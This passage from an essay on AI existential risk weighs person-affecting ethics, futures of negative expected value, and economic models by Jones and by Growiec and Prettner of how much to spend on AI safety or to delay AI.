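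A different reply accepts that the person-affecting view might be right. In a passage that opens an issue of Future Matters, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that we could be mistaken about this view and should therefore give possible future people some weight. So many people could exist that even a low weight would often make preventing extinction worthwhile. If each of $10^{16}$ future lives counts for 1 per cent as much as a present one, together they count for more than 10,000 times as much as everyone alive today.

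This has the same weakness as the averaging of moral theories that Moorhouse and MacAskill declined to endorse, since the theory with the highest stakes almost automatically determines the result. It also depends on the future being huge. In Thorstad's simple model with a 20 per cent risk, the future is worth four centuries, and 1 per cent of that is four years. People alive today have perhaps 40 years left on average, so their lives would matter about ten times as much. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply works well against someone who doubts only that possible people count, but much less well against someone who also doubts that there will be many of them.

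### A future worth nothing, or less

Stating the loss as a percentage also makes sense only if the future's expected value is positive. Suppose an aligned future has a 51 per cent chance of being worth 100 units and a 49 per cent chance of being worth −100, perhaps because people keep vast numbers of animals or digital minds in misery. Its expected value is 2 units. A 10 per cent risk of an AI takeover that leaves a future worth nothing lowers this to 1.8, a loss of 10 per cent. But if the takeover leaves a future worth −50, the expected value falls to −3.2, a loss of 260 per cent.

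When the chances are even, the aligned future has an expected value of zero, and we can't calculate what share of it is lost. When they shift by one more point, to 49 and 51, the expected value is −2, and a 10 per cent chance of ending up with nothing *raises* it to −1.8. Dividing the change by the starting value still gives 10 per cent, even though the change is now an improvement. A shift of two percentage points in someone's optimism is enough to turn a loss into an improvement.

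Optimists reply that people who can shape the future will mostly aim for things they like, and that very few want suffering for its own sake. Survivors can also change course if the future starts to look bad, which nobody can do after extinction. I find this moderately reassuring, but modern farming shows that people can cause enormous suffering as a by-product of getting something else, and survivors will change course only if somebody in power cares about the suffering.

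If someone expects the future's good and bad to nearly cancel, it is safer to state the loss on a fixed scale. If the best feasible future is worth 100 units, the fall in expected value from 2 to 1.8 is a loss of 0.2 per cent of humanity's potential. This loss is small for the same reason as MacAskill's figure for catastrophe. Someone with this view has more to gain from making bad futures less likely than from making survival more certain.

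### What the living stand to lose

Doubts about possible people and distant centuries don't weaken the case for protecting people alive now. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the US government's figure of about \$10 million for preventing one death. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth \$100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about \$85,000). If the danger comes within the next two decades, spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

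Jones then builds a model in which people choose how much to spend before a single moment of danger. If $s$ is the share of income they spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}$$

The value of life here is about 180 times a year's consumption (\$10 million divided by \$56,000). Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With a risk of 1 per cent and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right side comes to 1.8 per cent.

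Jones's main scenario is much more optimistic about how far spending reduces the risk. It assumes that half the risk is avoidable and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. On those assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. To allow for uncertainty, he ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has good data on how far money reduces the risk from AI, so the average is only as reliable as the ranges he chose for his assumptions.

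It is also unclear how far we can extend the \$10 million figure, and Tremlett doubted that we could learn anything about extinction from it. Christiano's 2023 estimate of the risk of a takeover that kills most people was 11 per cent. By simple multiplication, avoiding a risk that large would be worth \$1.1 million per person, or 13 years of GDP, which nobody could pay. This problem doesn't arise in Jones's model, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. When he allowed risks of up to 10 per cent, the average rose to only 20.7 per cent of GDP.

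The case for spending a lot is therefore fairly strong even if we ignore future generations, but it doesn't show that AI is the best use of the money. In a comparison summarised by Future Matters, Eli Lifland found that work on existential risks isn't clearly more cost-effective than ordinary global health work unless future people count.

A second economic model includes the benefits of AI as well as the danger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use "takeover" for any transfer of the important decisions to AI, even to AI that serves people well. They expect a takeover to end in doom if the AI is misaligned from the start, or if it starts out aligned but can't correct its goals when circumstances change. The probability of doom is

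$$p_1p_2\left[p_3+(1-p_3)p_4\right]$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that AI becomes able to do all valuable work, $p_2$ the chance that it then takes over, $p_3$ the chance that it is misaligned, and $p_4$ the chance that an aligned system can't correct itself. If the first two are 90 and 80 per cent and the others are 10 per cent each (invented figures), the result is about 14 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk of immediate extinction people should accept for faster growth. Consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year without a takeover, but might grow by 30 per cent a year with a successful one. Using a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, they find that the acceptable risk is about 1 in 100,000 under one assumption about how people value wealth and about 45 per cent under another.

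The 45 per cent comes from measuring wellbeing by the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount, no matter how rich people already are. The lower figure, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, comes from measuring wellbeing as $1-1/C$, where $C$ is consumption and $C=1$ is the bare minimum for survival. Wellbeing then cannot exceed 1, and rich people are already so close to that limit that even very large growth adds almost nothing.

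How close they are depends on where the minimum is. The published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, which means a minimum of \$1 a year for someone who consumes \$47,000 a year. If people consume 50 times the minimum instead, the same calculation gives an acceptable risk of about 1.1 per cent, more than 900 times higher. That limit is still strict compared with most estimates of AI risk, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 depends heavily on the assumed minimum. The model also assumes that no life is worse than death, so it can't represent a takeover that leads to mass suffering.

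Even with the logarithm, people should be willing to give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less absurd than it sounds because their income would be growing rapidly. At 30 per cent annual growth, consumption doubles in a little over two years, so they would return to their original standard of living in about seven years.

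This calculation differs from any estimate of a share of the long-run future because it discounts future benefits. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as the same benefit today, and one a thousand years away counts for practically nothing. Jones's main calculation leaves out future generations. Both approaches would show little loss if AI systems left everyone on Earth rich and safe but took the rest of the universe.

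The two kinds of loss can also support opposite conclusions about how fast to build AI. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the population. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, then for people alive today, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom estimates that lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay, so by his estimate a reduction of one ten-millionth of a point would justify waiting a year.
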